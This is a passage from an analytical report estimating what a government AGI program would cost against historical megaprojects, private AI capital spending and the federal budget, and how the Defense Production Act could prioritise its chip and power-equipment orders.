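| Interstate highways | About 35 | 129 | Roughly 600 | Roughly 0.6% | Roughly 3% |
| F-35 | Over 40 | About 400 | 400 or more | Under 0.05% | About 0.2% |
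| Railroads (mostly private) | Decades | Not given | Not given | 6.0%, unverified | Not applicable |

(The 2026 figures use the general rise in prices, about half since 2008. The choice of index matters. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* applies NASA's own index of aerospace costs and gets $309 billion for Apollo in 2025 dollars, half as much again as the table shows.)

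### What the money bought

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into factories. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, took 63%, and Hanford, the Washington State site that made plutonium, took 21%. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, took 4%. Nearly three-quarters of the total went to plant and the rest to operations. Plant made up 89% of spending at K-25, the most expensive single facility.

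Some of the Manhattan Project's spending was deliberate duplication. Nobody knew which way of making bomb fuel would work in time, so the Army paid for three methods of enriching uranium and for plutonium production. In the summer of 1944, when spending was at its peak, the two largest enrichment plants and Hanford were all in trouble. The project existed mostly on paper in late 1942, but 22 months later it had 125,310 workers, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013).

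By contrast, according to the Planetary Society, Apollo spent $9.4 billion on rockets and $8.1 billion on spacecraft. Most of that money went to designing these machines or building ones that flew only once. Another $5.2 billion covered ground facilities, salaries and overhead.

A state AGI program would look more like the Manhattan Project, since it would spend tens of billions of dollars on facilities and equipment before its researchers could train a frontier model. However, Oak Ridge kept enriching uranium into the 1980s, far longer than AI servers last.

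### How soon the budgets fell

Spending in both programs peaked well before they reached their goals. Manhattan Project construction peaked in early 1944, and total spending peaked in mid-1944, about a year before the first test. Spending then declined through 1945 and fell quickly after the war ended.

NASA's appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Funding for Apollo itself peaked a year later at $2.97 billion, then fell to $2.56 billion in fiscal 1968 and $2.03 billion in fiscal 1969, according to American Spacecraft's *Appendix H*. Fiscal 1969 ended three weeks before Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, with Apollo's annual funding almost a third below its peak. By fiscal 1974, NASA was no longer requesting money for Apollo.

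Funding surged early because design and construction cost more than the operations that follow. Dreier thinks this surge helped Apollo succeed by letting NASA deal with the hard engineering problems first.

An AGI program probably wouldn't follow the same spending curve, since it would have to keep expanding to stay at the frontier. The most expensive year would probably be the last one before AGI, or before the government gave up. A legislature that agreed to a peak of 0.4% of GDP for a program that followed Apollo's pattern could reasonably expect the bill to start falling after five or six years, but it would have no such assurance with an AGI program.

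### The same effort in 2026 dollars

A program's peak-year spending in today's dollars depends heavily on whether we adjust it for inflation, take the same share of current GDP, or take the same share of current federal outlays. The table uses GDP of $32 trillion and federal outlays of about $7.4 trillion.

| Peak year | At today's prices ($ billion) | Same share of GDP ($ billion) | Same share of outlays ($ billion) |
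|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 13 | 130 | 75 |
| Apollo, Stine's count | 24 | 130 | 160 |
| Apollo, Dreier's count | 30 | 160 | 210 |
| All of NASA | 47 | 250 | 325 |

For the Manhattan Project, the GDP method gives a figure ten times as large as the price method does, because the economy has grown so much since 1944 that the same share of it buys far more. The gap is also wide over a whole program. In *Project Apollo 1960*, a spreadsheet of the program's costs, Dreier calculates that Apollo would have cost $655 billion at an equal share of the 2020 economy. The same share of the 2026 economy would be about $1 trillion.

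At today's prices, the Manhattan Project cost less than one gigawatt of AI data center capacity, which costs about $40 billion. Apollo, including its space centers, cost about as much as five gigawatts.

The GDP share is still the better measure of willingness to pay, because it shows how much of its output a country gave up for one project, but it doesn't measure how much money a project needs. The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion because separating uranium isotopes and making plutonium are hard, and a country with half of America's GDP would have needed roughly the same plants at twice the share. Two projects happened to take 0.4% when the United States felt threatened by Germany and then by the Soviet Union, but that share isn't a natural limit. Energy research never got above 0.1%, and Stine points out that the threat there was mainly economic and that the program had several goals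 that sometimes conflicted. The historical shares behind Berg and Ho's budgets therefore don't show whether the money would be enough.

Berg and Ho also assume that spending stays at its peak for three years. Three years at 0.4% of GDP add up to 1.2%, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's total of about 1%. Their larger budget assumes three years of spending at NASA's peak share of GDP.

With the purchase price spread over the equipment's life, a state AGI program that matched OpenAI's or Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2026 would cost 0.15% to 0.23% of GDP a year, about half the Manhattan Project's peak. Matching the capacity OpenAI plans to have at the end of 2027 would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of GDP a year, in the same range as the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

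But governments usually pay for equipment when they buy it, which raises the peak. Buying those 12 gigawatts over three years would cost $160 billion to $190 billion a year, or 0.5% to 0.6% of GDP, a little above Apollo on the fuller count. Growing from there to 30 gigawatts in a single year would cost about $720 billion more. That is 2.25% of GDP, four to six times the peak of either program.

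## How does the bill compare with private AI spending and the federal budget?

Expanding a program from 12 to 30 gigawatts in one year would cost about $720 billion, almost exactly what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. These companies are often called hyperscalers because they run the largest fleets of data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) passed $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

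| $ billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 720–740 |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Fortune's article on the same results, matches the quarterly figures for Alphabet and Microsoft and the annual figures for Amazon and Microsoft.

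The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. Wall Street's consensus is similar, at roughly 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026).

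### How much of this is American AI investment?

The totals cover everything the companies build, anywhere in the world. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, notes. By Fitzgerald's figures, its cloud division took $51.1 billion of the third-quarter total, or about 65%. (He gives the share as over 73%, which his own numbers don't support.)

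Companies also treat leases differently. Microsoft's third-quarter spending is $45.2 billion in Chittum's article and $39.4 billion in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). The larger figure presumably includes finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat as purchases, while the smaller one counts only cash paid.

Epoch AI avoids most of these problems by starting from national statistics instead of company accounts. It adds up US investment in computers, data center construction and networking equipment. For computers, it counts only spending above the 2015–2022 trend. For construction, it uses the Census Bureau's survey. No official series isolates data center networking equipment, so Epoch estimates the world market from the sales and market share of Arista, a large supplier. It then assigns 70% of that market to the United States and adds a separate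 estimate for Nvidia's switches.

The method's weak point is the computer trend. Some of the growth above the trend may come from ordinary office equipment. But companies may also have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, in which case the method misses some AI spending.

Epoch AI's figure of 1.4% of GDP for the first quarter of 2026 comes from a short summary. The fuller text, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), gives about 0.8% for AI-related investment, which is the right figure for AI. It also gives about 1.5% for all computing infrastructure, which averaged 0.7% before the boom.

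| Measure | What it counts | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first quarter of 2026 | AI-related investment in the United States | 0.8% |
| Epoch AI, first quarter of 2026 | All computing infrastructure in the United States | 1.5% |
| TS Lombard, 2026 | AI and data center investment in the United States | 2% |
| Hyperscalers' guidance, 2026 | Four companies' capital spending worldwide | 2.3% |
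| Epoch AI, 2026 | AI capital spending worldwide | About 3% |

*AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that TS Lombard, an economic research firm, expects the United States to account for over 80% of $800 billion in worldwide AI spending this year. Timing explains part of the gap between TS Lombard's estimate of 2% of GDP and Epoch AI's 0.8%. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the hyperscalers spent nearly 60% more in the third quarter than in the first. If American AI investment grew at the same rate, it had reached about 1.3% of GDP by the autumn.

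Even the lowest figure for private spending is well above the 0.4% to 0.5% of GDP that the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost in their peak years, though much of the private money goes to serving customers rather than building a more capable model.

### Commitments for later years

The companies have also signed contracts for many years ahead. The four hyperscalers and Oracle, another cloud company, have committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The total consists of $1.3 trillion in leases that haven't started yet and $1.9 trillion in other orders. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Alphabet itself reports $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in future leases and other obligations.

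The $3 trillion total isn't comparable to an annual budget, because some of the leases run for 30 years and the total includes content deals unrelated to data centers. Most of it also isn't debt. A purchase commitment stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). In July, Leung (2026, *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt*) reviewed the five companies' filings and found about $430 billion of borrowing. The $1.65 trillion in his title consisted of future leases and purchase commitments.

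OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing from these companies, have signed contracts worth $730 billion and $672 billion respectively, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI's total is less certain because it publishes no accounts. Estimates for Anthropic vary with the date of the filing and the treatment of leases. Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion. The broadest count, from Anthropic's amended share prospectus of November, is $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

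None of this can be added to the hyperscalers' spending, because the two overlap. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Those companies build the data centers, and Anthropic's payments help them recover the cost.

Private spending figures are most useful for comparison with federal budgets when they are tied to specific dates. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's obligations fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. OpenAI told a prospective partner in July that it planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). This averages $171 billion a year, though it is a plan and not a set of signed contracts.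 Spending will presumably start below the average and end well above it.

So a publicly funded program matching one leading AI company would cost about $70 billion a year at Anthropic's current scale, or about $170 billion a year at OpenAI's planned scale. Both figures are consistent with the estimates based on the price of a gigawatt.

### What the program would take from the federal budget

| Federal spending | $ billion a year | $70 billion program | $170 billion program |
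|---|---|---|---|
| All research and development | About 200 | 35% | 85% |
| Non-defense research and development | About 100 | 70% | 170% |
| Non-defense AI research | About 3 | 23 times | 57 times |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 8.4 | 8 times | 20 times |
| Defense, enacted for fiscal 2026 | About 1,000 | 7% | 17% |
| Defense, requested for fiscal 2027 | About 1,500 | 5% | 11% |
| Net interest on the debt | About 1,000 | 7% | 17% |
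| All federal outlays | About 7,400 | 1% | 2% |

(The federal figures are rounded. Research totals are for recent years and move by several billion dollars depending on the definition.)

The federal research budget, the obvious source of money, is far too small. In the third quarter the four hyperscalers spent more on capital projects than the government spends on research and development in a year. They spend as much in about a day and a half as the government budgets for civilian AI research in a year. The Office of Science would be a natural place for a government AGI laboratory because it runs most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, but its whole budget would buy only about a fifth of a gigawatt.

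Taking the smaller program's $70 billion from non-defense research would leave $30 billion for medicine, space, energy and basic science combined. In practice, the program would need new money or money from defense.

A program of this size would dominate every part of the discretionary budget (the part Congress sets each year) except defense. The regular Pentagon appropriation for fiscal 2026 was about $840 billion. Other national security programs and extra money from a 2025 budget law bring the total to around $1 trillion. The administration requested about $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027. That increase of roughly $500 billion is about the purchase price of 12 gigawatts, so a president has already asked Congress for a one-year increase on this scale, though for ships, missiles and many other things.

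Congress can't divert the interest that the Treasury owes to bondholders, but borrowing for the program would add to it. Three years at $170 billion would come to $510 billion. If the government borrowed all of that at 4%, it would pay about $20 billion more in interest each year, which is more than twice the budget of the Office of Science and would raise the present interest bill by 2%.

### How companies can afford it

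Unlike a research agency, companies can draw on money from customers. The four hyperscalers and Oracle took in $542.9 billion from their operations in the first nine months of 2026, by Ehsan's count. Part of that comes from older businesses such as advertising and retail, but AI is bringing in more of it. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39% in a year to $46 billion a quarter, and Google's doubled to about $31 billion. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue that it has not yet booked. Lenders and shareholders can see from those contracts how the chips might pay for themselves.

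The five companies also cut spending on buying back their own shares to $13.6 billion in those nine months, from $81.8 billion a year earlier. That freed $68 billion, about the cost of the smaller program for a year.

They also borrow. Alphabet raised about $29 billion in debt, and in late October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in dollars since 2017. Other parties do some of the borrowing. Fitzgerald reports that Meta is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay for the rest by leasing the sites once they open.

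The last source is new shares. Alphabet raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and hasn't bought any back in 2026. SpaceX, which owns an AI division, raised a record $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO) in June. Anthropic broke that record in November with $81.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). That is more than it owes for the next year of computing. Going by the list in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), no earlier IPO had raised much more than $26 billion.

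Investors bought even though Anthropic had reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of the year. Its computing costs over that period were only around $20 billion, so most of the loss must have another cause, probably non-cash accounting charges. The buyers were paying for growth, as Anthropic's revenue was about thirteen times what it had been a year earlier.

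Without that revenue, a government would have to pay the whole bill with taxes and borrowing unless it sold access to the model, in which case it would compete with the companies it regulates.

### The strain in late 2026

The five companies' capital spending has exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time in records going back to 2011. Ehsan puts the spending at $556.9 billion for the first nine months, $14 billion more than their operations generated. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. Fitzgerald finds that the four hyperscalers, a group that excludes Oracle, still had $62 billion left after capital spending over a full twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier.

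Amazon accounts for much of the decline. Its free cash flow (what remains after capital spending) went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion, even though its operations brought in 29% more cash, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Shareholders have reacted to the decline, and Alphabet lost almost 13% of its value, or about $500 billion, the day after it reported its results, though weak search growth was part of the reason.

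The companies are under strain but so far have not pulled back. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and its finance chief says demand still exceeds supply. Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had first offered. Amazon's chief executive told investors that the company can fund its plan.

If private AI spending does fall, the decline could easily start with the AI developers, because their commitments to suppliers are much firmer than their customers' commitments to them. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and it now has $70.7 billion of obligations due within a year. Its chief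 executive, Dario Amodei, says it plans around a low-growth scenario for this reason. If Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't pay, the cloud companies would quickly be hurt too, since the two developers account for 89% of the computing contracts that AIStockWire counts.

A shortage of private capital is currently a poor argument for public funding. Even the $170 billion program would spend less than a quarter of what the four hyperscalers spend, and on the same kinds of chips and buildings. Its supporters have to base their case on control of the model or on work that companies won't do.

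A retreat would make the argument from capital much stronger, and it would probably make the program itself cheaper. Suppliers with cancelled orders would cut their prices, and owners of half-finished sites would need buyers. A slower race would save more, because if the leading company stopped at 12 gigawatts, the program could stop there too instead of buying another 18.

But the government would be deciding in worse conditions. The telecom boom of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2% of GDP, by Slok's figures, and its collapse tipped the economy into a mild recession. AI investment is now at about that level, and a similar collapse would reduce tax receipts just as the program needed money. Congress would also have to fund something that private investors had just decided wasn't worth the price. The companies would be asking for help at the same time, perhaps through public loan guarantees. A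 guarantee could keep a data center open without giving the government a model or any say over how it is trained.

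## Can the government get scarce chips and power equipment first?

Even with enough money, a government would have to wait behind the four hyperscalers. They and Oracle have $1.9 trillion on order, much of it presumably for the hardware a state AGI program would need. The Defense Production Act could move the government's order to the front. That should work well for gas turbines and fairly well for chips that Nvidia already has on order, but the act can't make a foreign factory produce more.

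### The queue

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, mostly in Taiwan. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory. It began making Nvidia processors in Arizona in 2025, but had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

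Large transformers reduce the voltage from a transmission line to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build each one to order. A site that generates its own electricity will usually also need gas turbines, two or three of the largest size per gigawatt.

| Item | Main makers | State of the queue | Where a US priority order has force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors and packaging | TSMC | Nvidia had about $500 billion of orders through 2026 by October 2025 | Nvidia itself, and TSMC in Arizona |
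| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix had sold all its 2026 output by October 2025 | Micron's American operations |
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, HD Hyundai Electric | A wait of about two and a half years in mid-2025 | US factories, about a fifth of American supply |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | GE Vernova had about 80 gigawatts ordered or reserved at the end of 2025 | US factories, including GE Vernova's main one |

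At the output GE Vernova planned to reach during 2026, about 20 gigawatts a year, its queue was about four years long. Anyone ordering now on similar terms would get a turbine around 2030 and a transformer in mid-2029. These dates are extrapolations from 2025, but the shortage of grid equipment had not ended by April 2026, when President Trump called American capacity to produce it "dangerously limited".

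The program's order would be large but not overwhelming. If the world's stock of AI chips tripled again in 2026, buyers acquired the equivalent of about 40 million H100s that year. Twelve gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips equal about 23 million H100s. Buying them over three years would take about a fifth of 2026 output each year, while buying them all at once would take more than half.

### How a priority rating works

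Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 for the Korean War. The act originally had seven parts, called titles, but Congress let four of them lapse after the war (Levin 2025, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*). The power to requisition property was among those lost, so the government can't use the act to seize chips. It can still insist on buying them, because Title I lets it put defense orders ahead of all others. Title I excludes employment contracts, so the program could use it to get processors but not researchers.

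For the program to qualify, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security, depending on the field, would first have to determine in writing that it is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The act's definition of national defense covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure. AI isn't on the list, but a program that served the military would fit easily.

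Agencies need written authorization to place rated orders, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024), a set of answers to companies' questions. The authorization comes from the bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, or from an agency acting for it. A contractor can get authorization too, so a company building the model for the government could place rated orders itself.

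A DO rating puts an order ahead of every unrated order, and a DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders as well. The Pentagon uses DO ratings routinely and reserves DX ratings for a short list of programs, such as the Trident missile.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025) describes the supplier's duties. A valid rated order has a rating with a code for the program, a delivery date, a signature and a statement certifying that it is for national defense. An order missing any of these is unrated. The supplier must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days, and a DX order within 10.

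Any firm located in the United States must accept a rated order, whatever orders it has already taken. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, and it can't cite unrated or lower-rated orders as the reason. It can cite orders of equal rank, so a DO rating is worth less when many other buyers have one. A firm may also refuse if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale or payment, or wants something the firm doesn't supply. The regulation also exempts things a firm makes only for its own use and hasn't sold for two years, which might protect some cloud companies' in-house chips.

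After accepting a rated order, the firm must postpone any lower-priority work that would delay it. The firm must also put the same rating on its own orders to American suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order. If the order is for a turbine, for example, the American foundry that casts the blades must make them ahead of lower-priority work.

Customers who lose their place in line have little recourse, because under the U.S. Code nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the act. But a firm that gives priority to an improperly rated order doesn't get this protection. The regulation also forbids suppliers to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, which would protect the program from some of the price increase that Berg and Ho left out of their estimate. The program would still pay more if prices rose across the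 whole market.

Title I also lets the government allocate a material across a whole market by making firms set some aside for future rated orders, directing what they do with it, or capping how much goes to a particular use. To do this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government couldn't otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

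The Commerce Department used this power in August 2026 to reserve tungsten scrap and "black mass", the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries, for American buyers. Since August 27, a one-year order has required American sellers to allocate all their monthly sales of these materials to domestic buyers, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS restricts exports of black mass tungsten waste and scrap* (2026). Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues (2026) trace the order to a presidential determination of a shortage on July 30, four weeks before the requirement took effect. A similar order could reserve part of Nvidia's output for a state program, leaving less for its private customers.

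### One chip order, from Washington to Taiwan

Suppose the Energy Department runs the program and orders one gigawatt of Vera Rubin racks, or about 256,000 processors, directly from Nvidia for roughly $32 billion. The secretary of energy can make the required finding only for energy programs, so the secretary of defense or homeland security would probably have to make it. The Energy Department then sends Nvidia a DO order for delivery in June 2027.

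Nvidia is in California, so the rules apply in full, and it has three weeks to answer. It may have promised its whole output for the first half of 2027 to Microsoft, Meta and others, but it can't refuse a rated order because of their unrated ones. It also can't accept on condition that TSMC delivers, because the bureau doesn't allow that. Nvidia has to estimate how many racks its manufacturers will finish by June, offer the earliest delivery date this allows, and tell other customers to wait.

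It must then pass the rating on to its suppliers in the United States. These might include Micron for memory and TSMC's Arizona plant, since the rules apply to every firm located in the country, regardless of who owns it.

The rating has no legal force at TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan. TSMC could still choose to move the order up, but the act would not protect it if another customer sued over late chips. The same is true of SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The rating does not bind even the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

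This limit is less of a problem for the first gigawatt, because TSMC is already making chips for Nvidia, and Nvidia only has to send some of them to a different customer. One gigawatt of chips is about 5% of what the world bought this year. The limit starts to matter when the program wants more chips than Nvidia can spare, because someone then has to persuade TSMC to take capacity from another customer, such as Apple.

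The US government would have to negotiate for priority from foreign suppliers. It has nonbinding supply arrangements with allies, including South Korea since 2023, under which foreign firms can volunteer to put American defense orders first. It doesn't formally recognize Taiwan, and would probably have to bargain with the Taiwanese government over tariffs, arms sales or access to American chipmaking equipment. Taiwan might agree, but the negotiations could easily take longer than making the chips.

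Large gas turbines would be much easier for the government to get first, because GE Vernova builds its large turbines in South Carolina, and Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi also have American plants. Transformers are harder, since about four-fifths of the large ones come from abroad.

### Paying for more output

Title III lets the government help firms expand supply by lending to them, guaranteeing their bank loans, subsidizing production, buying output or promising to buy it, and installing equipment in private factories. A promise to buy is most useful when a manufacturer fears that demand will disappear before a new factory pays for itself. Turbine makers have good reason to worry, because their orders collapsed in the early 2000s after a similar boom.

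Before the government buys or subsidizes an item, the president must personally determine that it is essential to national defense, that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time, and that the aid is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. Spending more than $50 million on one shortage requires an act of Congress. The president can waive these conditions in a national emergency. Loans and loan guarantees also need budget authority that Congress has already appropriated.

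The money can go only to firms that do substantially all of the contracted work in the United States, Canada, Britain or Australia, so the government couldn't use it to pay for a new TSMC factory in Taiwan or a new SK Hynix factory in South Korea. TSMC's Arizona plant might qualify, depending on how much of the contracted work happened in Taiwan.

Title III budgets have also been small compared with the cost of a single leading-edge chip factory, which is around $20 billion. By Levin's count, Congress put about $952 million into the act's fund from fiscal 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion from 2020 to 2025. The fund can't carry over more than $750 million of uncommitted money each year.

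The Pentagon asked for far more for fiscal 2027, about $30.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service lists $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions among the intended uses. All but about $400 million of the request depends on a special budget bill. Even the full amount would be less than the price of one gigawatt of AI data center capacity.

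### What presidents have done with the act

Presidents have also used Title I for civilian needs. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 rated orders and contracts for things like housing and electrical repairs. In April 2020, the health department used Title I to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for $489.4 million. President Biden used it in 2022 to relieve a shortage of infant formula.

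The Trump administration has since turned to energy, though accounts of its March 2026 order differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* describes the order as giving the Energy Department Title I authority over contracts for energy needs. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes it as granting authority to offer companies financial incentives. According to Levin, the department had held Title I authority over "all forms of energy" since 2012.

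The most likely explanation is that the 2012 order split the authority, leaving the Commerce Department with a separate Title I power to prioritize equipment that increases domestic energy supplies. The March order probably moved that power to the Energy Department. If so, the Energy Department can now prioritize orders for turbines and transformers without going through Commerce. In September Trump amended the delegations again so that the Interior and Energy departments could each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

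On April 20, 2026, Trump issued five Title III determinations, covering grid equipment, large-scale energy infrastructure, natural gas, coal and petroleum. The grid determination, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), applies to transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, transmission lines, the special steel in transformer cores and the tools for making them. Trump also waived the usual conditions, including the $50 million limit, by citing the energy emergency he had declared in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reads the determination on large-scale infrastructure as a catch-all, and it might well cover a power plant for a data center.

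But the determinations provided no money. Biden had made a similar finding about transformers in June 2022, and the shortage continued. The main funding this time is $1 billion that Congress set aside in July 2025, available until September 2027.

| Energy Department plans for Defense Production Act money | Up to ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | 425 |
| Oil refineries | 150 |
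| Coal export terminal in California | 75 |
| Transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia | 50 |
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | 42 |

The refinery figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) and the others from Roll Call. None of these projects expands a factory that makes transformers or turbines. The transmission project is the closest to what a data center needs, but it should add only 290 megawatts of capacity. Congress separately gave the Energy Department $375 million for the transformer supply chain in fiscal 2026. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the department could use that money to plan for the determinations but probably not to carry them out.

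### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The latest lapse ran from October to November 2025. Congress then extended the act to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30.

It has since postponed the deadline again, to December 11, 2026, through the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill. Trump signed the bill on September 2, after the Senate passed it 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law also bars the Pentagon from starting new production, so a program that depended on new defense production money couldn't have placed its orders this autumn even with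 the deadline extended.

The new deadline is six days away. According to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), Congress will most likely pass another stopgap lasting until February or March. It could easily renew the act in the same bill. The section that protects firms from lawsuits never expires, so a lapse would mainly stop the government from placing new rated orders. That would be awkward for a program that had to order new chips every few months.

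The House Financial Services Committee has voted 41 to 0 to approve a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to September 2031. As of August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. The House bill would let the president use Title I priorities only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. Under current law, he only has to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defense.

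This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the president declares national emergencies himself. The energy emergency already in force might cover turbines and transformers. Chips would probably need a new declaration, but a president who wanted a crash AGI program would presumably make one.

The bill would give the government more freedom to use Title III. It would raise the threshold for notifying Congress from $50 million to $100 million, drop the requirement for an act of Congress above that threshold, and let the fund carry over $2 billion instead of $750 million. But it would end the president's power to waive the notification rules for loans and guarantees.

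### Is it enough to go first?

Supporters of a state program can reasonably argue that ratings make the hardware attainable. A DO order takes priority over any commercial order from Amazon or Microsoft, and the program needs only a fraction of each year's chips. The Manhattan Project is a precedent, since General Leslie Groves obtained the authority to use the highest wartime priority rating within days of taking over the project in September 1942.

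The usual reply is that a priority rating changes who gets equipment first but doesn't increase the supply, so each rack the program gets is one that another customer doesn't get on time. General Motors was able to build 30,000 ventilators in about five months, but it had a partner with a working design, as well as idle workers and factory space, and there are no idle factories for leading-edge chips.

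The reply is right about total supply, but a program of a few gigawatts a year could probably still get its hardware by having its orders filled first. A rating can remove most of the time an order spends waiting in line, though not the time it takes to build the chips or transformers. Before the shortage, American buyers got large transformers in about a year. A rated order to an American factory might take close to that, instead of two and a half years.

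Ratings become less useful when too many buyers have them. During the Second World War, the military gave out so many high ratings that they no longer determined who got what, and the government had to allocate steel, copper and aluminum directly. A state AGI program with a DO rating would rank equally with ordinary missile orders, and perhaps with new power plants if the Energy Department makes full use of its new powers. The program might need the higher DX rating, which would require the Pentagon to agree that AGI mattered as much as its nuclear missiles.

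Growth is the bigger problem. If the program had to go from 12 to 30 gigawatts in a year to keep up with OpenAI, it would need about 34 million more H100-equivalents, or 85% of the total bought worldwide in 2026. Output should be larger by then, but only if TSMC and the memory makers keep building factories. Most of those factories will be in Taiwan and South Korea, where the U.S. government can't enforce Title I or spend Title III money.

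## Would a state program add computing capacity or take it from companies?

If manufacturers made no extra chips, a 12-gigawatt state program would leave the world with as much computing capacity as before, in different hands.

A state program could both add computing capacity and take it from companies. Government orders may lead manufacturers to make more chips than they otherwise would. The rest of the program's capacity would otherwise have gone to private users. The government may also combine chips that companies already use into a single project, which wouldn't increase total capacity but could make the largest training run much bigger.

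### Splitting a purchase into new and displaced chips

A simple market model needs two numbers. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of private demand, d, is the percentage by which private purchases fall. Suppose the government orders g percent of the market's output, and the price rises by p percent until supply and demand balance again. Manufacturers then make s × p percent more, and private buyers take d × p percent less. Together these have to cover the order:

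g = s × p + d × p, so p = g / (s + d).

The new share of the purchase is therefore s / (s + d), and the displaced share is d / (s + d). (The formula is only approximate for large orders.)

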